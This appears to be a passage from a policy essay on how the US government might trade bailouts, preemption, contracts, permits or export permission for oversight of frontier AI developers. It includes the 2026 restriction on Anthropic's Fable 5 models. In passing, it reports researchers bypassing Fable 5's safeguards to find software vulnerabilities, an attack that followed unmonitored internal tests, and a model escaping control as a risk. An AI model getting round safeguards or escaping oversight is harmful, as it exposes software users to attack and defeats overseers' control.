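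David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, ruled out any federal bailout for AI. Hours later, on 6 November, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He added that the company should fail if it made mistakes it could not fix. PC Gamer reports that he did want governments to build a reserve of computing power for their own benefit. However, Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI had earlier asked for data centres to qualify for federal manufacturing incentives.

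Three weeks earlier, in the *Conversations with Tyler* episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, the economist Tyler Cowen had asked Altman whether the government would end up insuring AI companies, as it does nuclear plants. Altman answered that once something is big enough, the government is "kind of the insurer of last resort", and that he expected this to happen with AI. The remark was closer to a prediction than to a request for a rescue, although it sounded like a request. He also said that he did not want the government writing OpenAI's insurance policies.

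If Altman's prediction is right, it undermines the exchange, because a developer that expects a rescue anyway has less reason to admit examiners in return for a formal promise of one. Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors likewise got their money back without paying for cover. Wheeler (2025), in *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*, asked what the public should expect in return if the government did support the industry. The public would have the best chance of getting terms it liked before a crisis, while the government could still refuse support.

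Loan guarantees would also give the government a stake in a developer's commercial success rather than its safety. If the government guaranteed $50 billion of the developer's debt, it would lose money when sales disappointed, whether or not the models were safe, so its examiners would study the company's cash and contracts. If the developer then wanted to pause training for safety reasons, as OpenAI did in 2026, the government would have a financial reason to object. Owning shares in the developer would create the same problem.

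### State laws, contracts, security and power

Developers would like Congress to replace state AI laws with a single national standard. OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation, published in June 2026, would adopt duties already found in California, New York and Illinois laws and override state rules on the same risks. Khan (2026) warns in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that Congress could override those rules at once, while a federal evaluator would need years to develop its methods and find staff. Under OpenAI's plan, the evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. Developers would thus get the full benefit long before the government could get much in return.

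An expiry date would reduce this problem. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state laws for three years. Congress could then check whether the federal system worked before renewing the benefit. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft under which developers would have to accept more in return, including a legal duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December, Trahan was reworking the Frontier Act to override only state laws weaker than its own requirements. That would protect residents of stricter states but leave the government less to offer developers.

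Government contracts are easy to withdraw, but a successful developer may be able to do without them. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which limited military agencies' and defence contractors' use of the company's products. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had objected to terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. By June, investors valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion. The dispute also shows that a government can use a benefit to make demands unrelated to making AI safer. Thomas suggests a narrower use of contracts, in which federal agencies would buy only from developers that met approved safety standards. The president could arrange this without a new law.

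If the government helped a developer with security, its officials might get inside the company without a separate bargain. OpenAI's blueprint lists classified intelligence, secure computing and weapons expertise among the things only the federal government can provide. Officials who helped guard a model's weights would learn much about how the developer works. But if the developer then obstructed examiners, the government could hardly punish it by withdrawing the help, because that would make the weights easier for a foreign spy to steal.

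Permits for data centres and power lines are becoming more valuable as opposition to construction grows. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres in 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), while the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting. A permit gives the government most of its leverage before construction starts. To keep some afterwards, it would have to allow operation only while access continues.

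### The restriction on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the government used permission as leverage. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity defenders. Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

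The Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick warned that he could restore the restrictions if the company broke its commitments.

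Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists more detailed commitments. The company promised government testers earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for their research. The government got these promises within 18 days. But Anthropic had already been cooperating on tests for nearly two years, so the restriction probably does not explain all of them.

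Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the restriction was justified, and both sides had reason to defend their decisions. An unnamed official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including those of its competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that government researchers had tested its safeguards and found them extremely strong.

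There was also no agreed standard for how serious a flaw had to be before the government would act. Developers can change their behaviour to avoid a penalty only if they know what will trigger it. Anthropic warned that applying the same test to every company would essentially halt new releases (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). During the same weeks, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and Altman complained mildly that the process was not "optimal".

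Each use of this power may also make it less effective. Some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. If foreign customers turned to other suppliers, an American export licence would be worth less to developers.

Permission to release a model gives the government less influence over how a company uses it internally. The restriction applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, so export law can limit some internal use. But the commitments Anthropic published mostly concern testing before release, model safeguards, and information about misuse. It is unclear whether they would have let an examiner see unmonitored internal tests like those at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face attack a few weeks later.

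In October, Politico obtained a draft bill in which Anthropic proposed a more predictable arrangement. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review developers and would have to report any imminent danger within 72 hours. In return, developers would get relief from some state laws and protection from sudden federal orders. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to convince a federal judge that there was a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

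It is reasonable to offer a fair process to a company that has just lost its main product for almost three weeks. But the government would be giving up the power that had just won it new commitments, in return for reviews by evaluators that developers could hire themselves. If a developer obstructed a review without creating an imminent danger, the government could not threaten a halt to make it cooperate.

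### Compulsion without payment

The government could also require access, as Wills proposes, by banning the training of very large models unless the developer submits to supervision. He points out that officials already supervise aviation, nuclear power, food and medicines. Governments can generally inspect a drug manufacturer's factory without offering it insurance. A requirement would also cover the two developers that declined the government's offer in the example, and it would not weaken their reasons to take precautions.

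In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) objects that banks cannot escape their supervisors because they need charters, deposit insurance and the central bank, while an AI developer could move abroad or publish its model for anyone to use. He is right that no American examiner can supervise the whole world's AI. But a large developer would find it expensive to leave its American data centres, staff and customers, and publishing its best model would give away much of what it sells. Congress could also make leaving less useful by banning American cloud companies from offering foreign models that had not passed the same safety tests, as Thomas proposes. Koonin himself supports giving a government body confidential access to the internal records of developers operating in the United States.

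Forcing AI companies to accept examination would require a statute specifying which companies it covered, what examiners could demand, and how a company could appeal. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created only a voluntary testing framework, and Koonin notes that it explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Courts might also limit inspections. In a 2015 case about hotel records, the Supreme Court held that a business must normally be able to contest a demand for its records before facing a penalty for refusing. The Court named only four industries so closely regulated that this protection did not apply, and none resembles AI. A law could provide for a quick hearing, but even that might delay examiners' access to the records they most urgently wanted.

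A voluntary exchange would avoid much of this litigation, because a developer that had agreed to inspections would have less to contest. But only Congress can commit public money to disaster cover or give developers dependable relief from state law. Without new legislation, the president can offer contracts, security help and export permission, but developers would value these less because the next president could withdraw them.

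Public opinion seems to favour requiring AI developers to accept oversight over paying them to accept it. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress in November 2026. Voters who want fewer data centres are unlikely to welcome public insurance for the companies that use them. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats won both chambers, with majorities of about 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Those majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto without Republican votes. Koonin writes that Trump withdrew a more ambitious version of the June order because he did not want to hinder American leadership in AI.

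Congress could combine the two approaches by requiring frontier developers to admit examiners and buy government insurance against disasters, much as it made Federal Reserve members join the insurance fund in 1933. Overconfident developers could not stay out, and the government would lose money if its examiners overlooked a danger. But developers would again have less reason to pay for precautions, so the scheme would depend on examiners noticing when developers stopped paying for them. It would also need support from legislators who want to force the industry to open its records and from legislators willing to commit public money.
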